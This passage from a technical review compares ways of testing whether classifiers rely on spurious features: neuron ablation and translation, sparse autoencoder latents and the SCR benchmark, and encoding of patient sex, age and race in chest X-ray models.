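They then altered the top-ranked neurons and let the remaining layers predict each word. This part covered 24 settings in English, Spanish and French, because it required software that could analyse the grammar of the predicted words. Ideally, altering the neurons for tense would turn "makes" into "made" without switching to a different verb.

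*Ablation* set the neurons to zero. *Translation* moved them from the average for the word's own value, z, towards the average for another value, z′:

$$\phi_j\;\leftarrow\;\phi_j+\alpha_j\,\big(q_j(z')-q_j(z)\big)$$

The coefficient αⱼ was 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and decreased to 0 for the lowest. For Spanish gender in layer 2, changing the top 50 Probeless neurons had these effects:

| Intervention | Wrong word predicted | Of all predictions: right word, wrong gender |
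|---|---|---|
| Translation | 49% | 37% |
| Ablation | 1% | 0% |

In most settings, ablating up to about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers tested, did not raise the error rate. Larger ablations mostly produced common words or stray punctuation, not the same word with a different gender.

With translation, Probeless had the highest share of errors that changed only the attribute in 19 of the 24 settings, usually with fewer neurons than the other rankings. The result was less clear for XLM-R, another multilingual model, where Probeless led in 11 settings, Linear led in 8, and they tied in the other 5.

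### Why the intervention decides the result

The same 50 neurons seem irrelevant under ablation but important under translation. One reason is that setting a neuron to zero does not give it the value it has for the other gender. Suppose a neuron averages 0.1 for masculine words and −0.1 for feminine ones. Setting it to zero removes some evidence that a word is masculine but adds none that it is feminine, and the other neurons still encode the gender. Antverg and Belinkov also did not mask any words, so the model only had to reproduce a word already in its input.

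Translation also changes the neurons' values much more than ablation does. In this example, ablation changes the neuron by 0.1 for a typical masculine word, while translation with a coefficient of 8 changes it by 1.6. Smaller coefficients changed the attribute less often. The later layers respond to these neurons, but they may respond much less within the range of values the neurons take for real words.

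Ablation tests whether the model needs a neuron, while translation shifts the neuron's activation to see if the output changes. Translation is closer to a test of reliance, provided the shift is no larger than the one the bias attribute would cause.

The comparison between rankings also gives Probeless an advantage, because translation moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its group averages, and Probeless selects the neurons with the largest differences. For a given number of neurons, translating those selected by Probeless therefore moves the representation furthest, which may be why Probeless also caused more errors of other kinds. The result is only moderate evidence that differences between averages identify the neurons a model uses, and even weaker evidence that correlations, which leave out the spread, do so.

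Translation can also make a core feature seem spurious when the data has the training proportions. The dimension z₁ = y + noise responds only to the bird, but if class and background agree in 95% of images, its averages over the two backgrounds differ by 1.8. Shifting z₁ by this amount would change many predictions and make the model seem to rely on the background. Calculating the averages within each class or on a balanced sample avoids this.

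### Correlated substitutes

Suppose two neurons always have the same value and a later neuron fires if either is active. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both may change the prediction. The two neurons have the same correlation with the background, and that correlation doesn't indicate whether another neuron duplicates the one being measured. Amjad and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in a 500-neuron layer of a CIFAR-10 network. About 100 informative neurons were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about 250 neurons to stop the layer from working.

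In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) studied how redundancy affects which neurons are selected. They re-examined a claim that a few neurons in a language model indicate *hallucinations*, answers with no basis in fact. For each of three sets of questions, they trained a linear probe on 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B to distinguish correct from hallucinated answers. A penalty on absolute weights left only 4 to 10 neurons with a nonzero weight. The probes detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.81 on general trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on web questions.

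Of the 22 neurons the probe selected, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, two selections of equal size would typically have shared about 60% to 80% of their neurons. When they instead penalised squared weights, which spreads weight over similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection still ranked at the top. A sparse probe can therefore be accurate while choosing partly arbitrarily among similar neurons. The correlation diagnostic is less arbitrary because it scores each neuron separately and would flag similar neurons together.

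Suppressing nine of the neurons lowered accuracy on the trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues say this confirms that the neurons have a causal effect, since the change was statistically significant. However, suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, only about one point less than suppressing the selected neurons. Doubling the selected neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. These results are weak evidence that the neurons control hallucination, but suppressing a few neurons in an important group might have little effect if the others can compensate. Suppressing whole groups of correlated neurons would be a better test.

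Training a new classifier on the remaining neurons, as Darbinyan and colleagues did on Waterbirds, avoids part of this problem. However, it shows what information those neurons contain, not what information the original classifier used.

### Satellite images and "fishing" neurons

Ablating neurons can also have no effect because they are inactive. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, built a system that captions the images that most activate a neuron and summarises the captions. They applied it to a ResNet-50 that sorts satellite images into ten kinds of land cover. The system labelled 41.65% of the neurons in the ResNet's last block "fishing". Removing all of these neurons did not change accuracy in any of the ten classes, and overall accuracy stayed at 95.26%.

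The neurons were more likely inactive on satellite images than redundant, because redundancy would probably not leave every class exactly unchanged. Bai and colleagues drew the activating images from a mixture of satellite images and ordinary photographs, so "fishing" may describe only the photographs. If so, the neurons' correlations would be undefined on satellite images but could be high on the mixture. This is a good reason to compute correlations on the kind of images the model will classify.

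Removing the 29.74% of neurons labelled pink or purple lowered accuracy to 24.33% overall and to zero in six classes, including forest and pasture. Bai and colleagues conclude that these colours are spuriously correlated with those classes. The result shows that the model depends on these neurons, but they may also carry information other than colour, and colour can be a legitimate clue to land cover. Removing the same number of active neurons at random might also lower accuracy sharply, so that comparison would be useful.

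### Interventions that create an effect

An intervention can also produce an effect that is absent from the model's own computation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give the example of a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron with no outgoing weights that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. This neuron encodes gender perfectly but cannot affect the output.

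Now take a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number:

$$v=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,\,1)$$

The first coordinate is the inert neuron and the second is the number direction. The experiment runs the model on two singular sentences, one about a man and one about a woman, and replaces the first sentence's component along v with that of the second. The sentences' representations differ by (2, 0), so their components along v differ by √2, and the replacement adds √2 · v = (1, 1) to the first sentence's representation. The 1 in the second coordinate shifts the verb towards the plural. If the shift is large enough, the model changes "is" to "are", which makes gender seem to control the verb's number.

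Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a *parasite feature* and found examples in real models. In Pythia-1b, they trained an intervention that made the verb's number depend on the subject's gender, although English has no such rule. In Llama-3.1-8B, another intervention seemed to locate the carried one in the addition of two-digit numbers, but removing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They acknowledge that other parts of the model may compensate for the removal, so the small drop does not prove that the model didn't use those dimensions.

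The same could easily happen in a search for a background direction on Waterbirds. A representation often still encodes the background after a new head has stopped relying on it, and the head's weights provide a direction that controls the predicted bird. An intervention trained until changing the background component changes the prediction may succeed by combining the encoded background with that direction.

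Changing the network's original neurons avoids this problem, since an inert neuron has no effect whatever its value. On Waterbirds, one can also use natural values by running the network on the same bird over land and over water, then copying the flagged dimensions from one representation to the other. Copying every dimension reproduces the full effect of changing the background. Copying only some can still mislead if one of them is a suppressor like z₂, so one needs to compare the effect of the flagged dimensions with that of the full swap.

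## Experiments on sparse autoencoder features

A single neuron may mix several features or represent only a small part of one, so researchers often use the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead, hoping that each latent represents one concept. Most experiments with latents use language models, and the bias attribute is typically the gender of the person a text describes.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

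The encoder turns a representation φ into a much longer list of latents h, and the decoder rebuilds the representation from them:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,\phi+c_E),\qquad \hat\phi=W_D\,h+c_D$$

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents, so most latents are zero for any one input. A variant called TopK drops the λ term and keeps only the k largest latents. Column j of W_D is the direction that latent j adds to the representation when it is active. A typical dictionary has 16,000 or 65,000 latents, of which 20 to 200 are active at a time.

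Latents seem to be better axes than the original coordinates. In *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise professions, languages and product types from very few dimensions. Classifiers using coordinates of the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, were about 65% accurate, and those using latents did better for every autoencoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested two published autoencoders at the same layer and measured accuracies of 72% and 76% with the best single latent, and 85% and 87% with the best five. The residual stream is an easy baseline to beat because nothing forces its individual coordinates to be meaningful. The gain from one latent to five suggests that many concepts lack their own latent.

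### The ceiling for rare latents

Suppose a latent is active on 1% of inputs, always with the same strength and only when the bias attribute b is present, and b is present in half of all inputs. The latent never fires without b, yet its correlation with b is only 0.10. In general, if a latent is active on a share p of inputs and b is present in a share q, with p no larger than q, the correlation cannot exceed

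$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}}$$

A latent that fires on half of all inputs, with b present in 55% of those cases, also has a correlation of 0.10. A perfectly specific latent and a nearly useless one can therefore have the same correlation coefficient, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. If activation strength varies, the rare latent's correlation is even lower.

With 100 of 65,000 latents active at a time, the average latent is active about 0.15% of the time, so an activity of 1% is not unusually low. The average latent's correlation with an attribute present in half the inputs cannot exceed 0.04. For the same attribute, a correlation threshold of 0.5 would exclude every latent active on less than 20% of inputs.

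*Precision* and *recall* separately measure two things that the correlation combines. Precision is the share of the latent's active inputs that contain b, and recall is the share of inputs with b on which the latent is active. The rare latent has a precision of 100% and a recall of 2%, while the common one has 55% for both. High precision with low recall would be expected if the autoencoder had divided a concept among many specific latents. It can also result from *feature absorption*, in which a general latent does not activate because a more specific one already covers the input. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that misses an arbitrary 5% of them.

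Precision is reliable only with a large sample. Among 1,000 inputs, the rare latent would be active on about ten. If an unrelated latent is active on ten inputs, the chance that all ten contain b is about 1 in 1,000, so in a dictionary of 65,000 such latents, about 64 would have perfect precision by chance.

The *difference in means* is the latent's average activation with b minus its average without b. Multiplying it by the weight that a linear head gives to the latent's direction yields the latent's contribution to Δ, the average shift in the score. A rare latent can contribute a lot if its activations are large. The difference in means does not correct for rarity, and for a fixed activation strength it falls faster than the correlation as the latent becomes rarer.

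For text, averaging a latent's activations over a whole passage makes nonzero values less rare. If a latent had a 1% chance of being active on each token (a word or part of a word), independently of the others, it would be active somewhere in 72% of 128-token passages. Karvonen and colleagues average over tokens before choosing latents by their difference in means.

### The Spurious Correlation Removal test

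*Spurious Correlation Removal*, or SCR, tests whether a classifier with a planted bias uses particular latents by removing them. It grew out of SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects latents and removes those that seem irrelevant to the task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the procedure, and SAEBench includes it in the following form:

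1. Take biographies of people in two professions, such as professors and nurses, with labels for profession and gender.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict profession from a language model's representations, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession coincide perfectly, so the classifier learns both.
3. Train a separate probe to predict gender.
4. Rank the latents by their contribution to the gender probe and select the top n.
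5. Set those latents to zero and add back whatever part of the representation the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that nothing else changes.
6. Apply the biased classifier, without retraining it, to a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses.

The score compares three accuracies for profession:

$$S_{\mathrm{SCR}}=\frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}}-A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}}-A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

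A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy before the ablation, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained to predict profession without the bias. If these were 70%, 80% and 95%, the score would be 0.4. A score of 1 means that the ablation recovered all the accuracy lost to the bias, and a negative score means that it lowered accuracy.

All three accuracies in the formula must be measured on balanced data. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the formula with a base accuracy of 95% on biased data and a best accuracy of 75% on unbiased data, so an ablation that lowered accuracy to 75% would get a perfect score.

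### Attribution instead of correlation

Step 4 does not use the correlation between a latent and gender. The attribution score of latent j is

$$I_j=(d_j\cdot w)\,(M_{1j}-M_{0j})$$

where d_j is the latent's decoder direction, w contains the weights of the gender probe, and M₁ⱼ and M₀ⱼ are the latent's averages over the two genders. The test ranks latents by the absolute value of I_j, which is the latent's contribution to the difference between the probe's average scores for men and women. It has the same form as a dimension's contribution to Δ, with the gender probe in place of the classification head.

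The ranking can therefore differ greatly from a ranking by correlation. Suppose the rare latent from the earlier example has an activation of 20 whenever it is active, and the probe gives its direction a weight of 0.5. Its correlation is only 0.10, but its difference in means is 0.4, so its attribution is 0.2. Suppose another latent is active with a strength of 1 on half of all inputs, and b is present in 80% of those inputs. Its correlation is 0.60, but if the probe gives it a weight of 0.1, its attribution is only 0.06.

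Attribution to a gender probe still measures encoding, because it uses the weights of the probe, not those of the biased classifier. The 2024 paper also tried a selection method closer to measuring reliance, which ranked latents by their attribution to the biased classifier and used a language model to discard those related to profession. The language model agreed only moderately with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). SAEBench uses the gender probe, which requires fewer resources and doesn't depend on such a judge.

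The evidence that the biased classifier relies on these latents comes from the ablation, because removing them can change the predicted profession only if the classifier gives some weight to their directions.

### How much of the bias the latents carry

Chanin ran the test five times on each of four published autoencoders. The average scores were as follows:

| Latents removed | Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents |
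|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Removing the latents that contribute most to the probe never recovered even half of the lost accuracy. For three of the four autoencoders, removing 500 latents was worse than removing 100, probably because the additional latents also carried information about the task.

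Gemma's larger dictionary did worse than its smaller one when the test removed up to 50 latents. Karvonen and colleagues found the same tendency for most types of autoencoder, and it remained when they varied the number of latents removed. They attribute this to larger dictionaries splitting concepts into narrower ones, so a small set of latents covers less of the original concept. The exception was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow concepts together and generally improved with size.

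Redundant latents have a similar effect. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and removed 20 latents. When the eight differed only in their random starting weights, the score for professors and nurses was 0.021. When each one learned to reconstruct what the previous ones had missed, the score was 0.066. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the first combination contained more than 20 similar gender latents, so removing 20 left some in place. All their scores were low, and for architects and journalists none exceeded 0.013.

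A low score therefore does not show that the classifier ignores gender, which it may read from latents that the test did not remove.

### Doubts about the benchmark

Chanin, who also helped develop SAEBench, concluded in May 2026 that researchers should stop using SCR to evaluate autoencoders, partly because its scores are noisy. With ten latents removed, the larger Gemma autoencoder's score varied so much between runs that two autoencoders tested once each would have to differ by about 0.03, nearly a fifth of the score, before a researcher could call either better.

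The score can also fall as an autoencoder trains. Chanin trained four autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and tested them at 28 points during training. With 500 latents removed, SCR declined over training, which would suggest that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. With ten removed, it declined for two of the four.

The most serious evidence comes from artificial representations built from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on them and measured how closely the latents' directions matched the true features. The rank correlation between this match and the SCR score was 0.65 with ten latents removed, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder, with the true directions and activations of the 4,096 most frequent features. With ten latents removed, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one.

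Setting latents to zero may be part of the reason. Suppose one latent equals the profession and another equals gender, both coded as 0 or 1. A classifier trained only on cases where the two agree could add them, predict "professor" when the sum is above 1 and "nurse" when it is below 1, and choose at random when it is exactly 1. On balanced data the latents disagree half the time, so its accuracy is 75%. Setting the gender latent to zero makes the sum 0 for nurses and 1 for professors. The classifier then chooses at random for every professor, so accuracy stays at 75% and the SCR score is 0, even though the ablation removed gender completely. Replacing the latent with its mean of 0.5 would raise accuracy to 100% and the score to 1.

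SCR does detect a failure that correlations miss. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a published autoencoder, so that each latent fired on the same inputs as before but added the wrong direction to the representation. The SCR score fell from 0.21 to about zero, while the accuracy of probes on the five best latents stayed at 86%. The correlation diagnostic would not change either, because it uses only the latents' activations.

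The criticism mainly concerns using SCR to rank autoencoders. If removing a set of latents raises a classifier's accuracy on balanced data, that is still evidence that the classifier relied on them. Researchers also still use the score for comparisons, as in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026).

### Latents that match a feature but never respond to it

Some evaluations check only whether a latent's decoder direction matches the direction of a known feature, without using activations. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) tested whether such matches have any causal effect. A small artificial network compressed 32 features into 8 numbers and represented 22 of the features well. Bal trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on these numbers and matched each feature to the latent with the most similar direction. A match counted as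 a recovery if the absolute cosine similarity between the two directions was at least 0.90.

In a poor autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) never fired when their feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. The same was true of 2 of the 22 in a good autoencoder. The 77% is a share of all 22 matches, most of which were below the 0.90 threshold, although Bal's abstract presents it as a share of the features that passed. The relevant figures come from a more carefully controlled rerun, in which the latents for 3 of 18 recovered features in the poor autoencoder and 2 of 22 in the good one never fired.

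The two failures in the good autoencoder had cosines above 0.999. Each involved a pair of features that the network had stored in opposite directions along one axis. The autoencoder learned one latent for the axis, and because latents cannot be negative, it fired for only one of the two features. The latent was therefore useless for detecting the other feature, but forcing it to a negative value still produced that feature, with an effect 200 to 300 times the average effect on the remaining features.

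Matching directions has this weakness, which checking activations would reveal. A latent that never fires when a feature is present cannot correlate positively with that feature, and its precision and recall are zero. The attribution score in SCR is safer than either approach alone because it combines the decoder direction with the difference in activations.

Bal's test of a real model was much smaller. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only 7 of 83 concepts in GPT-2 small had a matching latent, and one of these latents never fired. A single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal defined each concept's direction from only eight positive and eight negative prompts, so the poor matches may be due to inaccurate directions as much as to the autoencoder.

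### Removing spurious latents without labels

Models such as CLIP can classify images without further training. They turn an image and several descriptions, such as "a photo of a celebrity with blonde hair", into vectors and choose the description most similar to the image. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the ICLR conference, adapted the attribution score to this setting. Their method, DIAL, needs the names of the bias attributes but no labelled images. For an attribute such as "male", the score of latent j is

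$$S_j=(M_{1j}-M_{0j})\cdot\cos(d_j,\,e)$$

where e is the vector for a text describing the attribute. CLIP itself decides which images have the attribute, and the text vector replaces the weights of the gender probe. DIAL selects the highest-scoring latents until they account for a chosen fraction of the total score. It then looks for images that CLIP may have misclassified, because they lie far from the centre of their predicted class or disagree with their nearest neighbours. From these images only, it removes part or all of the component that lies in the directions of the selected latents.

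A second version, DIAL+, does not need attribute names. It finds latents whose removal changes an image's predicted class and selects those that do so most often among the suspicious images. This comes closer to testing whether the model relies on a latent, although removing a core feature can also change the prediction.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group accuracy, uncorrected | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
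| CelebA | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 83.4% |
| CelebA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 73.4% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 52.8% | 42.3% |
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | BiomedCLIP | 42.2% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| COVID-19 X-rays | BiomedCLIP | 44.8% | 48.3% | 48.3% |

The large gains on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 suggest that the model's predictions depended on the removed directions. With the smaller model, DIAL+ hardly helped, and a method that only averages text descriptions reached 60.3%, more than either version of DIAL. Yalavarthi and colleagues suspect that a phrase like "land background" covers scenes too varied for one text vector to capture.

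They also found that selecting latents by their share of the total score worked better than selecting a fixed number. Representing a patch of colour may take fewer latents than representing a landscape, which is another reason to distrust comparisons that remove exactly 10 or 20 latents for every attribute.

Projecting out the directions of the selected latents also worked better than setting those latents to zero. This may be because projection removes the contribution of other latents that point partly in the same directions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from latents that the score did not select, which makes the result weaker evidence about the selected ones.

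## Medical imaging: patient attributes encoded in disease models

Patient attributes can be relevant to disease, unlike the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which the researchers made irrelevant to the bird's species. Age changes how a chest X-ray looks and also raises the risk of many diseases, so a feature dimension that correlates with age may be a shortcut, or it may respond to changes that ageing and disease have in common. Networks also encode patient attributes that doctors cannot easily see. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), a linear probe predicted sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays better than experienced radiologists did. The probe used the representation of a *foundation model*, a network pretrained on a large collection of data for reuse in many tasks.

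### Patient groups along the principal components

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues studied a network trained to detect 14 conditions. Their main dataset was CheXpert, which has 127,118 chest X-rays from 42,884 patients who identified as White, Asian or Black. They first trained probes to predict race from frozen representations. The AUROC was 0.78 to 0.80 when the disease model had trained on all patients and 0.77 to 0.79 when it had trained only on White patients. It was also 0.77 to 0.79 for a network trained only on ordinary photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 even for a network with random weights. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence of what the disease model learned.

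Glocker and colleagues then reduced the 1,024 feature dimensions to principal components and compared patient groups along each of the first four. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and can detect a difference in spread that a correlation would miss. To limit confounding, they resampled the test images so that the racial groups had equal sizes and similar ages and disease rates. They also trained a second, *multitask* network to predict sex and race as well as disease. The table gives p-values corrected for the number of tests. "Disease" compares images labelled "no finding" with images showing pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs.

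| Quantity compared | Disease | White/Asian | Asian/Black | Black/White | Men/women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, component 1 | <0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.019 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Disease model, component 2 | 0.010 | 1.00 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.25 |
| Disease model, "no finding" logit | <0.0001 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Disease model, effusion logit | <0.0001 | 1.00 | <0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.24 |
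| Multitask model, component 1 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.0003 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Multitask model, component 2 | <0.0001 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Multitask model, "no finding" logit | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.70 | 0.0009 |
| Multitask model, effusion logit | <0.0001 | 0.75 | 0.0002 | 0.018 | 0.034 |

In the multitask model, the first component mainly reflects sex, disease separates best along the second, and race appears mainly in the third and fourth. No two patient groups differ significantly along the second component. Disease detection was about as accurate as before, so a network can strongly encode sex and race in directions not aligned with disease. Glocker and colleagues take this to suggest that sex and race are largely unrelated to the disease prediction.

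This conclusion is less secure because men and women differ in both of the multitask model's disease logits, even though they do not differ along its disease component. The output layer uses all the components, so one that mainly encodes sex can still affect the logits through its weight. The p-values do not show how large these differences are. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the disease model uses race, but they caution that their plots could miss weak relationships. Even on the resampled images, the disease model detected effusion less often in Black patients than in White patients (72% against 78%), whereas resampling removed the differences between groups for "no finding".

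Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, applied the same tests to a foundation model pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. They compared four pairs of groups along each of the first three components, which mainly capture disease. Ten of the 12 comparisons showed significant differences for the foundation model, compared with four for the earlier disease model. Disease detectors built on the foundation model also had larger performance gaps between patient groups. Their score for effusion (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average over all groups, and their score for "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women. The model that encoded more patient information along the disease components thus also had larger gaps, but two models are too few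 to tell whether the encoding caused the gaps, and the models also differed in training data and method.

The first few components can also miss an attribute, because principal components are ordered by variance and the attribute may explain little of it. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, plotted the first two components for six models and saw no clear pattern by sex, age or race. Yet a linear probe on one of these models, MedImageInsight, reached an AUROC of 0.98 for sex, 0.87 for age and 0.78 for race. When they subtracted one patient group's average representation from another's, the differences were small and spread over many dimensions, so the correlation diagnostic might find no dimension that stands out.

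### Thirteen detectors on the same representations

Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) benchmarked 13 shortcut detectors from *ShortKit-ML*, their toolkit for running many detectors on the same representations. One is a diagnostic of this kind, which tests each dimension separately for differences between patient groups. The others include probes, clustering methods and measures of unequal error rates.

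Cajas and colleagues created artificial data with 1,000 examples and 128 dimensions, then shifted a few dimensions between two groups. The dimension-wise test found exactly the shifted dimensions in every run, even at the smallest shift of 0.2 standard deviations, but it also raised a false alarm in 40% of runs with no shift. On chest X-rays, it never flagged sex, age or race in the full patient samples for any of seven networks on CheXpert or four on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. On CelebA, it flagged all three gender-related attributes they tested.

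The test found nothing for sex in one MIMIC-CXR network, RAD-DINO, even though a probe identified sex almost perfectly from the network's 768 dimensions. If the information were spread evenly across the dimensions and their noise were independent, each dimension would need a correlation of about 0.08 with sex to allow 99% accuracy. With 1,491 images, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.10, and sampling variation would lift roughly a fifth of the dimensions above it. An even spread therefore doesn't explain the result by itself. If the noise is correlated, a probe can succeed with weaker correlations in each dimension, because subtracting one dimension from another can cancel shared noise. The toolkit's rule for flagging an attribute may also be strict.

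The detectors often disagreed. On CheXpert, 6 to 8 of the 13 flagged sex, and 6 or 7 flagged age and race. On MIMIC-CXR, 5 or 6 flagged sex, and 5 flagged age and race. These counts overstate the evidence because three detectors flagged every artificial dataset that had no group difference. The three are a principal-component search for a bias direction, a search for small sufficient subsets of the input, and demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives each group a positive prediction. Cajas and colleagues recommend leaving them out, which reduces the counts to 3 to 5 of 10 on CheXpert and 2 or 3 of 10 on MIMIC-CXR.

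Even the reduced counts include a frequency-based detector that flagged all the null data once the representation had 512 dimensions. Without that detector, only a clustering method flags age and race in three of the four MIMIC-CXR networks. In each network, exactly the same detectors flagged age and race, although one would expect a network to encode the two differently. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to the yes-or-no thresholds, which hide differences in strength.

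Cajas and colleagues also repeated the analysis among patients with the same diagnosis, which serves the same purpose as a within-class correlation. On CheXpert, an average of 6.6 of the 13 detectors still flagged sex, or 3.6 of the remaining 10 when the three unreliable ones were excluded. Diagnosis therefore probably does not account for all the encoding of sex. They point out that this result does not show that a model relies on sex or that patients come to harm.

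### Does more encoding mean more unfairness?

On one reading, a model that encodes an attribute more strongly also uses it more, so its errors differ more between patient groups. The main evidence for this comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They used probes to measure how strongly each model encoded an attribute, then calculated the difference in error rates between two groups, such as patients aged 18–40 and 80–100. The error they counted was calling a sick patient healthy for the "no finding" label, and missing the disease for each disease label.

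| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | age | 0.82 |
| No finding | sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | sex | 0.59 |

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, but their p-values imply that each of these correlations was calculated from only about 24 to 34 models. The models differed in settings such as the learning rate, and some settings may lead a network both to encode more of everything and to make its errors more uneven. The correlations therefore don't establish that encoding causes the gaps. Yang and colleagues also say that a model may encode an attribute without using it.

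Their tests at other hospitals are more persuasive. They chose models using only data from the original hospital, then measured fairness gaps on outside data for 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. On average, choosing the model that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps on the outside data than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among training methods, adversarially removing the attribute from the representation gave the smallest gaps. Low encoding was therefore useful for choosing a model, whatever the mechanism.

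On the other reading, encoding is often incidental and matters only if the training data make the attribute useful. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) tests this by varying how strongly a model encodes age. Its method, ShorT, adds a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same representation used to predict the disease. During training, ShorT multiplies the gradient from this output by a chosen factor before it reaches the shared layers. A positive factor strengthens the network's encoding of age, and a negative one weakens it. Training with 25 factors and five random seeds gives 125 models per dataset.

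For each model, Brown and colleagues froze the representation and measured the average error in predicting age from it. This error was 11.9 years in ordinary effusion models, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 years for always guessing the average age. They measured unfairness by how fast the true and false positive rates changed with age. If unfairness rises and falls with how strongly age is encoded, they infer that the model uses age as a shortcut. Since a larger error means weaker encoding, a shortcut should produce a negative correlation between age error and unfairness.

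| Task and training data | Age difference between patients with and without the condition | Rank correlation of age error with unfairness | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased sample | 11.2 years | −0.67 | <0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced sample | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne, skin photographs | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

Strengthening the link between age and effusion in the training data made the correlation much stronger, and removing the link made it disappear. The effect is clearest among models that encoded age equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Their performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age when they were trained on the balanced sample and 47% when they were trained on the biased one. The strength of encoding is therefore a poor guide to this variation when models are trained on different data.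 This is compatible with the correlations Yang and colleagues found among models trained on the same data.

The data linked age to acne more strongly than to effusion in any of the effusion samples. The models encoded age and performed unequally across ages, but Brown and colleagues found no significant relationship between encoding and unfairness. They suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older patients or less accurate labels. The contrast with the original effusion data is weak, because the two correlations (−0.18 and −0.22) are nearly the same and happen to fall on either side of the usual threshold for significance.

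They also tested race and cardiomegaly on CheXpert. They measured encoding by how well a probe predicted race, so a shortcut would give a positive correlation. The correlation was 0.47. Some models with weaker encoding of race were fairer than the original model and just as accurate. This is better evidence of a harmful shortcut than the original effusion data, where reducing the encoding of age improved fairness only slightly and lowered accuracy.

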